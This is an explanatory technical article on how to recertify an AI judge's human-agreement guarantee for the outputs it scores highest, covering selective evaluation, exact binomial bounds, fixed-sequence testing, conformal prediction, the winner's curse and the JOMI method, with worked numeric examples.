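# Recertifying AI judge agreement on top-ranked outputs with selective inference

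## What does a human-agreement guarantee for an AI judge promise?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models in place of a person. Developers use AI judges to run benchmarks, supply training signals and rank models, because these jobs involve more outputs than people can read. A judge is useful only to the extent that its verdicts match those people would give, so statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed ways to guarantee a stated rate of human agreement, calibrated on a sample of outputs that people have labelled. That rate is an average, and it may not hold for the outputs the judge scores highest, which are the only ones many users keep. Recertification means giving those outputs a new agreement statement that is valid after the selection. Its methods come from selective inference, the part of statistics that deals with claims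 about items chosen by looking at the data.

The running example is a company with a pool of 10,000 answers written by a customer-service model. The judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that people would accept the answer. A score above 0.5 counts as the verdict "accept" and a lower one as "reject". The judge's confidence is the larger of the score and one minus the score. The company draws 500 answers at random and shows each to three raters. The majority vote is the human label, and human agreement means that the judge's verdict matches this label. The 500 answers, with their scores and labels, form the calibration set.

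A majority label hides some disagreement among annotators. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back when they should not act, three annotators marked 200 agent responses as abstaining or not, and were unanimous on 91.5% of them. The judge differed from the majority label on only 4 of the 200, but that figure doesn't measure its agreement with each annotator.

The calibration set and the answers still to be judged must also be exchangeable, meaning that reordering all the items together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Someone who saw all the answers could not tell which ones had gone to the raters. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives two standard cases, independent draws from one distribution and random draws without replacement from a finite set. The company's random draw is an example of the second.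 Labelling the first 500 answers of the month, or the ones customers complained about, would not guarantee exchangeability.

### Selective evaluation

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start from the observation that a judge does not have to rule on everything. In their scheme, selective evaluation, the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. They work with pairs of answers, where the verdict is which of the two people would prefer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the same kind of guarantee to a judge that marks single answers correct or incorrect, which is close to the company's case. The guarantee reads:

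P(judge agrees with the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The error level α is the disagreement rate the user will tolerate among future answers that pass the threshold. The failure probability δ is the accepted chance that the company sets λ too low because the 500 answers it drew for calibration happened to be unusually easy. With α and δ both at 0.10, at least 90% of the calibration sets the company might have drawn give a threshold above which the judge disagrees with people on at most 10% of answers. For the remaining sets, the guarantee doesn't limit disagreement. When Jung and colleagues repeated their procedure on 1,000 random splits of a summarisation dataset with δ = 0.10, the judge met the target in 90.8% of them.

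The guarantee is valid with any measure of confidence, but a poor measure makes the judge abstain more often. This lowers the certified share, the fraction of outputs for which the method issues a certificate (papers on selective prediction call this coverage). Judges tend to assign too high a probability to their own verdicts. Jung and colleagues instead use a measure they call Simulated Annotators. They prompt the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one annotator's past preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

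### From a count of disagreements to a bound

Suppose that N(λ) calibration items pass the threshold λ and that the judge disagrees with the human label on d of them. The ratio d/N(λ) estimates the true disagreement rate R(λ), but it can come out too low by chance. If the items are independent draws, d follows a binomial distribution with N(λ) trials and rate R(λ). One can then ask how high the true rate could be before a count as low as d becomes implausible:

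R⁺(λ) = sup { R : P(Bin(N(λ), R) ≤ d) ≥ δ }.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the disagreement rate R at which the probability of seeing d or fewer disagreements falls to δ. It is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation. For any single threshold fixed beforehand, the true disagreement rate exceeds the bound in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

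The upper bound on the disagreement rate depends heavily on sample size. If the 200 responses in *AgentAbstain* were independent draws, 4 disagreements would give a bound of just under 4% at δ = 0.10. A smaller check in the same paper found 2 disagreements among 80 items. The observed rates are nearly equal (2% and 2.5%), but the bound for the smaller sample is about 6.5%. With no disagreements, the bound R solves (1 − R)^N = δ, and it takes 22 items to bring it below 10%.

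The company also has to choose λ. If it computed the bound at a hundred thresholds and took the loosest one that passed, it would have a hundred chances to be misled by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing.

1. Before looking at the labels, fix α, δ and a list of thresholds, ordered from the strictest to the loosest.
2. Compute R⁺ at the strictest threshold. If it exceeds α, stop and certify nothing.
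3. If it does not, go on to the next threshold and repeat the test.
4. At the first failure, stop, and keep the last threshold that passed.

Here are invented counts for the company's 500 calibration answers, with α = δ = 0.10:

| Threshold λ | Answers passing | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound R⁺ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% | pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | pass |
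| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | pass |
| 0.80 | 270 | 20 | 7.4% | 9.9% | pass |
| 0.75 | 330 | 28 | 8.5% | 10.8% | stop |

The company keeps λ = 0.80. About 54% of its answers will get a certified verdict, and the rest will be judged by people or left unjudged. At λ = 0.75 the observed disagreement rate still looks acceptable, but a true rate above 10% could too easily have produced it.

Five tests at δ = 0.10 have a combined failure probability of at most 0.10 because they are run in order. Call a threshold bad if its true disagreement rate exceeds α. The procedure can end at a bad threshold only if the first bad threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ, regardless of what happens further down the list. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With a hundred thresholds, one with no observed disagreements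 would need 66 items to pass instead of 22.

*Learn then Test* (2021) contains the general version of this result, in which any order fixed in advance gives valid error control. A finite list of thresholds therefore stays valid even if disagreement doesn't rise steadily as λ falls, but the certified share suffers, since one early stretch of high disagreement ends the search. The papers on AI judges leave this somewhat unclear. Jung and colleagues justify their order by noting that disagreement tends to rise as λ falls. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats this monotonic pattern as an assumption underlying the guarantee, and shows that the pattern weakens when the judge must pick one answer out of many.

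The first threshold in the list needs care for a similar reason. Jung and colleagues suggest starting at a threshold such as 0.999. If only ten calibration answers reach that confidence, even ten agreements give an upper bound of about 21% on the disagreement rate, and the procedure stops at the first threshold. A sensible list starts at a threshold that a few dozen calibration answers are likely to pass.

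The same method extends to several judges. Jung and colleagues use a cheap model first and pass the answers on which it abstains to a stronger one. They calibrate each judge on the items on which all earlier judges abstained, and give each an equal share of δ. The probability that any judge's disagreement rate exceeds its limit is then at most δ, and the disagreement rate of the whole chain cannot exceed the highest rate among its judges.

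### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage probability, rather than deciding when to trust a verdict. The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses a trained model and a separate calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes conformal prediction as a way to turn any heuristic measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one.

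The company could define the misfit of a label as one minus the probability the judge gives to that label. It would compute the misfit of the human label for each of the N calibration answers, sort the values, and call the value at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ q, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new answer, it would return every label whose misfit is at most q.

With nine calibration answers and α = 0.20, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the sorted misfits are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.88, then q is the eighth, 0.62. A new answer with score 0.85 has misfit 0.15 for "accept" and 0.85 for "reject", so the set contains only "accept". A new answer with score 0.52 has misfits 0.48 and 0.52, so the set contains both labels, which amounts to an abstention.

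The proof for the simple case ranks the misfit of the new answer's true label among the ten values. Under exchangeability and without ties, every rank is equally likely, so this misfit is at or below the eighth-smallest calibration value with probability 8/10. The proof doesn't depend on the judge's quality, so even a useless judge would reach 80%, by returning both labels most of the time.

The 80% conformal guarantee covers the whole stream of answers, so the rate of agreement can be lower among the sets with one label. Suppose that 40% of the sets contain both labels and therefore cannot miss. If the overall miss rate is 20%, all the misses fall on the other 60%, where one verdict in three is wrong. Picking out the single-label sets is already a selection, and the guarantee applies only before that selection.

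### Average and high-probability guarantees

The 80% is an average in a second sense, because it is taken over the calibration set as well as the new answer. It describes what would happen if the company drew a fresh calibration set each time, but the company draws only one. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that when (1 − α)(N + 1) is a whole number, the coverage probability for a given calibration set follows exactly a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(N + 1) and α(N + 1). With nine items and α = 0.20, there is roughly a one in five chance that this probability is below 70%. With 499 items and α = 0.10, its standard deviation is only about 1.3 percentage points, but close to half of all calibration sets still give coverage below the nominal 90%.

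A user who wants the statement to hold for the set at hand can run the same rule at a stricter level. For 499 items, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, that level is about 0.08, calculated from the Beta distribution. For this stronger statement, Angelopoulos and colleagues require independent draws from one distribution, because exchangeability alone does not make the sample quantiles settle near the true ones. The binomial bound of Jung and colleagues has the same requirement. A random sample that is small relative to the pool is close enough to independent for practical purposes.

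Average guarantees also exist for selective evaluation. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates a pairwise judge by keeping a total over the calibration set. Each accepted verdict subtracts α from the total if it agrees with people and adds 1 − α if it disagrees. The method takes the loosest threshold λ at which the total is −1 or less, which leaves room for the one new item whose label nobody has seen. This condition is equivalent to d + 1 ≤ α N(λ), where N(λ) is the number of accepted verdicts and d is the number of those that disagree with people.

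In the table above, this rule accepts the threshold of 0.75, where the exact bound stopped, because 28 disagreements among 330 give 28 − 33 = −5. At least 66% of answers would then receive a verdict, against 54% under the exact bound. Badshah and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson bounds and fixed-sequence testing conservative for this reason, and they are right if only the certified share matters. But in their own results at α = 0.10, the disagreement rate averaged over 1,000 random splits was between 0.097 and 0.099, so many single splits could have exceeded the limit. That may be acceptable to a team that recalibrates every week, since good and bad weeks offset each other. A team that relies on one calibration for a year has more reason to accept fewer verdicts in exchange for the guarantee that δ provides.

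### What neither guarantee covers

Whichever version the company chooses, the guarantee bounds a rate over the whole group of answers that are drawn the same way as the calibration answers and pass a rule fixed before they arrived.

The guarantee does not give the probability that a particular answer is right. Answers with confidence 0.81 and 0.99 both pass the threshold of 0.80, and the 10% limit applies to all passing answers as a group. More data would not provide a guarantee for each answer without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a theorem for inputs with a continuous distribution, where no exact input recurs. Under this theorem, any method that guarantees coverage for each input separately, whatever the data distribution, must include every possible label with probability at least 1 − α. For an accept-or-reject verdict at α = 0.10, the method must include each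 label at least 90% of the time, so it must return both labels at least 80% of the time.

Guarantees for groups are easier to obtain, provided the groups are named beforehand. The company could get one guarantee for billing questions and another for technical questions by calibrating each separately on its own labels. Without separate calibration, agreement can be poor in one group even when the overall rate is good. In all four disagreements in *AgentAbstain*, the judge labeled the response an abstention and the human majority did not. Roughly a third of the responses carried the abstention label, so the judge was wrong on about 6% of its "abstained" verdicts and on none of the others, while its overall error rate was 2%. The company faces the same risk because its confidence threshold lets through both firm rejections and firm acceptances, while the highest-scoring answers are all acceptances.

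Nobody can say in advance which outputs will be top-ranked, because whether an answer is among the best 100 of 10,000 depends on the scores of the other 9,999. The ranking can take two forms. In the first, the company scores a pool of m outputs, usually answers to many different prompts, and keeps the top K, for example to use in training. This ranks answers to easy questions against answers to hard ones, and some prompts may end up with no answer in the top K. In the second, called best-of-n, the model writes n answers to one prompt and the company keeps the one the judge scores highest. Every prompt, however hard, then keeps one answer, and the ranking only compares answers to the same question.

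## Why can the guarantee fail for the outputs the judge scores highest?

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Overrating and underrating may cancel out across a whole pool, but not among the highest-scoring answers, since an overrated answer reaches the top more easily than an underrated one of the same quality. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. The judge's agreement with humans on these top answers can still be higher or lower than across the pool, depending on how the judge's errors are distributed.

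### The winner's curse with normal errors

Suppose the judge's score S is the sum of an answer's quality Q and the judge's error E, where Q and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of four standard normal draws averages 1.03, so the highest of four scores averages 1.03 × √2 ≈ 1.46. With 64 answers, the highest draw averages 2.34 and the highest score averages about 3.3.

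Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of a score. The highest-scoring of four answers has an expected quality of 0.73, and the highest-scoring of 64 has an expected quality of 1.66. The other half of the top score is, on average, error in the answer's favour.

An agreement rate requires a cut-off. Suppose people accept an answer when Q is above zero and the judge accepts it when S is above zero.

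| Answers compared (n) | Expected winning score | Expected quality of the winner | Human agreement on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 81% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 98.5% |

The last column is simple to derive. People accept an answer with score s with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a random answer, this probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner, it is the largest of n such values, which averages n/(n + 1). Agreement for n = 4 is slightly above 4/5 because all four scores are occasionally negative, in which case the judge rejects the winner and is right more often than not.

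Between n = 4 and n = 64, the overstatement in the judge's scores more than doubles, yet people's agreement with the judge rises by 17 points. An inflated score therefore does not by itself show that people agree less with the judge on the outputs it scores highest.

The share of one half comes from giving quality and error equal variance. Hu and Tang (2026) derive the general rule for normal distributions in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If quality has variance s² and independent errors have variance e², the winner's true lead over the average candidate is, on average, a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of its measured lead. When candidates differ little in quality compared with the size of the errors, almost all of the measured lead is noise.

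Hu and Tang tested the rule on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang used a small set of test questions to pick the best one and a separate set to measure how good it really was. With 16 questions for picking, the winner's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the task and model. In complete runs with 16 questions for picking, the final score exceeded accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256, it did so by 1 to 5 points.

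These experiments involved no AI judge. Their error came from using few test questions, so adding questions reduced it. A company can't reduce a judge's error on a particular answer in quite the same way. Scoring the answer several times averages out random error but not systematic bias, such as a tendency to score confident wording too highly.

Some users don't need to correct for the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection bias in randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, the loss from not choosing the truly best option. Regret depends on which option the user chooses, not on how inflated its estimate is. In the normal model, a company that just wants good answers can sort by score and ignore the inflation. It has to be more careful if it quotes an agreement rate for the winners or uses that rate to justify skipping human review.

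### When errors gather at the top

A judge's errors can be rare but sometimes very large. Of 1,000 answers, such a judge might badly overrate 20 that people would reject, putting them in the top 20 places. If its verdict is wrong on 2% of the other 980, or about 20, it disagrees with people on about 40 answers in total. Agreement is then about 96% overall but zero in the top 20.

If the judge's other errors are spread evenly down the ranking, agreement recovers only slowly as the company keeps more answers.

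| Answers kept from the top | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0% |
| 50 | 59% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 200 | 88% |
| all 1,000 | 96% |

The 96% is correct, and so is a certificate based on it, but the certificate limits only how many disagreements there are, not where they fall in the ranking. If the disagreement rate among all answers passing a threshold is at most α, and the company keeps only the top fraction f of them, the disagreement rate among the answers it keeps can be as high as α/f, or 100% if f is smaller than α. At the threshold of 0.80, about 5,400 of the company's 10,000 answers pass, so a 10% limit permits about 540 disagreements, which could include all of the top 100 answers.

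Random calibration labels may not reveal the problem. If the judge overrates 2% of the company's pool in this way, a calibration set of 500 contains about ten such answers, all with the highest scores. Fixed-sequence testing that begins with a strict threshold would start with these answers and certify nothing. But if the company begins with a looser threshold that 400 calibration answers pass, it will see about 18 disagreements, or 4.5%, and issue a valid certificate at α = 0.10. Rarer overrated answers are harder to detect. If a pool of 10,000 contains 20 of them, a random calibration set of 500 has roughly a 36% chance of containing none.

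Choosing among more answers also makes this kind of error worse. Suppose each answer to a prompt independently has a 2% chance of being badly overrated, and an overrated answer always outscores the others. Best-of-n then picks an overrated answer 8% of the time with n = 4 and 73% of the time with n = 64. In the normal model, the same increase in n raised agreement to 98.5%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect score must eventually lower true quality.

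### Why conformal sets can fail after selection

Split conformal prediction assumes that the new answer's misfit is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration misfits. Selecting the answer by its score breaks this assumption. Suppose the misfits of the nine calibration answers run from 0.03 to 0.88, and the company picks out a new answer because its score is 0.99. The misfit of the human label is 0.01 if people accept the answer and 0.99 if they reject it, so it ranks either first or last among the ten misfits. Exchangeability doesn't determine how often each case occurs. The method returns the set containing only "accept", which is wrong whenever people reject the answer.

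*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) describes the general problem that, after selection, the calibration items are no longer exchangeable with the selected item. An observer who sees the scores can now tell them apart because the selected item has an unusually high score.

The effect can be large on real data. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) used a deep-learning model to predict which molecules are active against an HIV target, in a dataset where only 3% were active. They built conformal prediction sets and selected the molecules whose set contained only the label "active", as a chemist looking for leads might do. Across all test molecules, the prediction sets missed the true label at close to the nominal rate. Among the selected molecules, however, the error rate was about 80% at a nominal level of 10%. It was above 35% even at a nominal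 level of 1%, which Jin and Ren cite as "more than 30%".

This happens largely because so few molecules were active. At the 10% level, roughly 90% of the sets contained both labels and so couldn't be wrong, which left about 10% of the molecules for selection. Since only 3% of all molecules were active, at least 70% of the selected ones had to be inactive. The errors still made up no more than about 10% of the whole test set, as the guarantee requires.

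A pool of customer-service answers that people mostly accept is a less extreme case. The result more closely describes what happens when good outputs are rare, such as when a model makes many attempts at a difficult programming task and few work. Judges' difficulty in recognising invalid outputs matters in this situation. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Consensus* that language models used as judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

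Assuming those two figures are exact, when 90% of outputs are valid, the judge agrees with people on 89% of them, and 92% of the outputs it accepts are valid. When only 20% are valid, agreement falls to 39%, and 24% of accepted outputs are valid. An agreement rate measured on mostly valid outputs may therefore be a poor measure of the judge's reliability on the answers that best-of-n keeps for hard prompts.

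### How well AI judges choose among answers to one prompt

A judge can also show high agreement across many prompts but be weak at ranking answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026) examined this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and the highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random. A stored reference score between 0 and 1 served as the measure of true quality.

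The correlation between judge and reference scores was 0.47 over all prompts and answers, but fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both scores. The judge picked the answer with the best reference score for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

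recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks),

where each term is an average over prompts. Recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. For a prompt whose four answers have quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages about 0.74 and a perfect one gets 0.90. Recovery of 21% corresponds to an average of about 0.78.

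The overall correlation (0.47) is higher than the within-prompt correlation (0.27) because scores vary more between prompts than among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Differences within prompts therefore contribute only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

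Adding easy comparisons makes the overall figure even less informative. When Landesberg included a deliberately bad fifth answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart.

Ties were another obstacle. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and about 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received equal scores. At least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts, so random tie-breaking often decided the winner. If scores and quality were normally distributed without ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, which was 27%, instead of the actual 21%. That difference leaves out part of the effect of ties, because ties also lower the correlation.

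Landesberg then asked the judge to compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which increased recovery under both methods. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four.

Direct comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test that picked the winner among four answers by having the judge compare every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. Direct comparison may still be worthwhile for two candidates, but these small tests give no reason to expect it to help with four.

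#### What the reference scores measure

Landesberg took the reference scores as given from an earlier evaluation pipeline. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a benchmark with the same five kinds of answer to about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, for which GPT-5 produced the reference scores. If Landesberg used those scores, the main result concerns agreement between AI models and includes no human labels.

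Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge in the main study, but a correlation of 0.47 would be surprisingly low for one model scoring the same answers twice. The judge scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano, the judge in the 2025 benchmark. When Landesberg compared GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5.2, the correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to those in the main study. GPT-5's much higher recovery in the 40-prompt test also suggests this. The evidence is circumstantial, but until someone confirms which model was the judge, the 21% is a poor estimate of what GPT-5 can do.

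Landesberg also found this difference between overall and within-prompt correlation in tests of five named judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

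Within-prompt correlation was lower than overall correlation for every judge, and recovery stayed close to the within-prompt figure, as the normal model predicts. The results vary widely between judges, so one judge's figure shouldn't be applied to another. A separate test on 512 mathematics prompts used the correctness of the answer as the reference instead of a model's opinion. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was 30%.

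Most best-of-n systems sample all their candidates from one model, whereas the main study mixed answers from different models and prompts. Landesberg's only test of single-model sampling used 24 prompts, too few for a precise estimate. Recovery was 2.2%, despite an overall correlation of 0.70.

Low recovery is also different from low agreement. People may find all four answers acceptable, and then a judge that picks one at random loses some quality but still returns an acceptable answer. Recovery was also above zero, so the judge's picks were better on average than random ones. Landesberg's results are good evidence that overall agreement is a poor guide to choices within a prompt, but they don't show that agreement falls sharply among the answers the judge picks, as happens in the example of the 20 overrated answers.

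Recalibrating the scores would not improve the choice either, because any strictly increasing transformation keeps the answers in the same order, so the same answer still scores highest. When Landesberg applied a standard recalibration of this kind to the five judges, overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery changed by only 0.3 percentage points.

### When selection does no harm

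Selecting outputs by score is harmless when the judge disagrees with people no more often on top-scored outputs than on the rest. In the normal model, the judge disagrees less often on top-scored outputs because a high score usually indicates high quality, even though it overstates it. The company's hypothetical calibration counts follow the same pattern.

The scores could be trusted even after selection if they met a stronger condition, which is that they match the acceptance rate at every score level. For example, people would accept 97% of the answers scored 0.97. If the top 100 answers had an average score of 0.97, people would then accept 97 of them on average, even though the company chose them for their scores. A judge that is well calibrated only on average can fail this condition at the top, where the error is hard to detect because there are few answers.

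Selection can also make an ordinary guarantee too cautious. In applications to drug discovery and health-risk prediction, Jin and Ren found that standard conformal sets could cover selected items either too rarely or more often than promised. If the judge is right about 99% of the top answers and the company needs only 90%, a method calibrated on the whole pool may return both labels for answers the company could safely have accepted, and raters then spend time on them unnecessarily.

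The company can't tell from the overall agreement rate which case it is in, and its calibration set is little help if the company keeps very few answers. The top 100 of 10,000 answers are the top 1%, so only about five of the 500 calibration answers will score that high. Even if the judge agrees with people on all five, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its disagreement rate is 37% at δ = 0.10.

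## How can agreement be recertified for a fixed number of top-scored outputs?

A calibration set drawn from the whole pool consists mostly of answers that would never have reached the top. Jin and Ren get a valid statement for the selected answers by calibrating only on the labelled answers that could have taken their place. Their method, JOMI (Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference), comes with a selection-conditional guarantee, which bounds the error given that the company selected the answer:

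P(prediction set contains the human label | answer is in the top K) ≥ 1 − α.

JOMI takes its name from Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates separately within categories fixed beforehand, such as the company's billing and technical questions. JOMI also treats "selected" as a category, even though membership depends on the other answers in the pool.

### Swapping a labelled answer into the pool

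The company swaps one selected answer with one calibration answer, so that the labelled answer is in the pool and the selected one is in the calibration set, and then reruns the selection. If the labelled answer makes the top K, it joins the reference set, which is the group of calibration answers that stay exchangeable with the selected answer after selection. After testing every calibration answer this way, the company builds an ordinary split conformal set for the selected answer, using the reference set in place of the full calibration set.

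Suppose the pool holds five answers with scores 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.71, and the company keeps the top two. The calibration set holds four labelled answers, scored 0.95, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.60. Swapping the selected answer scored 0.93 with the labelled answer scored 0.91 changes the pool to 0.97, 0.91, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.71. The labelled answer ranks second, so it joins the reference set. The labelled answer scored 0.88 would rank third, behind the 0.90, so it stays out. The reference set therefore contains the labelled answers scored 0.95 and 0.91. The selected answer scored 0.97 has the same reference set.

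This holds in any pool with distinct scores. When the company removes a selected answer from the pool, the other K − 1 selected answers still rank above every unselected answer. A labelled answer put in its place makes the top K exactly when it scores higher than the best unselected answer, which had the (K + 1)-th highest score in the original pool. That score is the same whichever selected answer the company removes. For top-K selection, the reference set is therefore every calibration answer that scores above the best unselected answer, and the company can find it without performing the swaps.

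The cut-off is the highest score that missed selection, not the lowest selected score. The effect of this one-rank difference is clearest when K = 1. If the winner's score were the cut-off, every reference answer would outscore the winner, so the scores would distinguish it from them. With the runner-up's score as the cut-off, the winner can fall anywhere among the reference answers. *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2024) also moves the cut-off down by one rank, and Jin and Ren show that for top-K selection the two methods return the same prediction sets.

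AI judges often give tied scores, as Landesberg's did. The company can break ties by attaching a small random number to each answer in both the calibration set and the pool before ranking them. The number then counts as part of the score and stays with its answer in a swap.

The company in the running example drew its 500 labelled answers from the pool, so it can rank all 10,000 answers together and keep the top 1,000, of which about 50 will have labels. Those 50 are the reference set, and the certificate applies to the other 950 or so. The argument is simpler here because swapping two answers cannot change the cut-off of a joint ranking. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result in a few lines for any selection rule that treats all the answers alike, whatever their order. Reordering the selected answers does not change which ones are selected, so they are still exchangeable after selection.

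Some selection rules have no single cut-off. For example, a company might choose the set of answers with the highest total score that it can review within a budget. It would then have to rerun the selection for each swap. Jin and Ren did this for pairs of drugs and disease targets, using simulated development costs and an approximate solver. Ordinary conformal intervals missed the outcomes of selected pairs much more often than they should, while JOMI's miss rate matched the chosen level.

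### Why the reference set restores the guarantee

The proof assumes that the selection rule does not depend on the order of the calibration answers and that, given the rest of the pool, these answers are exchangeable with the selected one.

1. Put the N calibration answers and the selected answer in one bag, and hold the rest of the pool fixed. By exchangeability, each of the N + 1 answers in the bag is equally likely to be the one that came from the pool.
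2. Some of the answers in the bag, say r + 1 of them, would make the top K if they sat in the pool. Which ones they are depends on the contents of the bag and the rest of the pool, but not on which answer actually came from the pool.
3. The company did select the answer from the pool, so it must be one of these r + 1, and each is still equally likely.
4. The other r are the reference set. The selected answer's misfit is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the r + 1 misfits, which is all that split conformal prediction needs.

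The result is also close to exact when the reference set is large. If misfits never tie, the coverage probability given selection is at most

1 − α + E[1/(1 + r)].

With 50 reference answers and no ties, coverage exceeds the nominal level of 1 − α by at most 1/51, or about two percentage points. Ties can make the excess larger, but coverage is still at least 1 − α. Jin and Ren also give a randomised version whose coverage is exactly 1 − α.

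### A certificate from 50 labels

Suppose 50 labelled answers score above the cut-off. The judge accepts every answer at this end of the ranking, so it agrees with people whenever they also accept the answer. The simplest misfit is 0 for the label "agree" and 1 for "disagree".

At α = 0.10, the conformal threshold q is the misfit at position ⌈51 × 0.9⌉ = 46 in the sorted list. If at most 4 of the 50 disagree, at least 46 misfits are 0, so q is 0 and the prediction set contains only "agree". If 5 or more disagree, q is 1 and the set contains both labels, which tells the company nothing. For a reference set of any size r with d disagreements, the set is {agree} when

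d + 1 ≤ α(r + 1).

All the selected answers share one reference set, and this misfit does not depend on an answer's own score, so either all of them get {agree} or none do.

Under this formula, even d = 0 fails the test at α = 0.10 when there are fewer than nine reference answers. About five labels are available for the top 100 answers, so the method would return both labels no matter what the raters had said.

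### Acting only when the set is {agree}

JOMI bounds the probability that an answer's set misses the human label, given that the answer is in the top K. The company will presumably skip human review when the set is {agree} and send the answer to raters otherwise. This is a second selection, and this guarantee does not cover it because it averages over all the top-K answers. A set with both labels always contains the human label, so it counts as a success even though the company learns nothing from it. The error rate among the {agree} sets alone can therefore be higher than the bound.

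Suppose people would reject 20% of the answers above the cut-off. If draws are independent, people will reject 4 or fewer of the 50 reference answers in only 1.8% of calibration sets. The overall miss rate is then 20% of 1.8%, or about 0.4%, far below the 10% limit. But whenever the company skips review, people would reject 20% of the answers it releases.

With 50 reference answers and this misfit, the overall miss rate never exceeds about 5%, whatever the true disagreement rate. This is well within the guarantee, but only because the method often returns both labels when the judge is poor.

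The exact binomial bound that Jung and colleagues use can give a more useful statement from the same 50 labels. At δ = 0.10, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the disagreement rate is 7.6% after one disagreement in 50 and 10.3% after two. To certify at α = 0.10, the company can therefore allow at most one disagreement instead of four.

| True disagreement rate above the cut-off | Chance of at most 4 disagreements in 50 (conformal set is {agree}) | Chance of at most 1 (exact bound passes) |
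|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 2% | 99.7% | 74% |
| 5% | 90% | 28% |
| 10% | 43% | 3.4% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 0.02% |

A certificate is false if the true disagreement rate exceeds 10%. When the rate is just above that, the conformal rule gives a false certificate for about 43% of calibration sets, compared with 3.4% for the exact bound. The exact bound could allow false certificates for up to 10% of sets, but disagreements come in whole numbers, and tolerating two would exceed that limit.

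The exact bound doesn't give the probability that an issued certificate is false, because that also depends on how often the company tests judges this poor.

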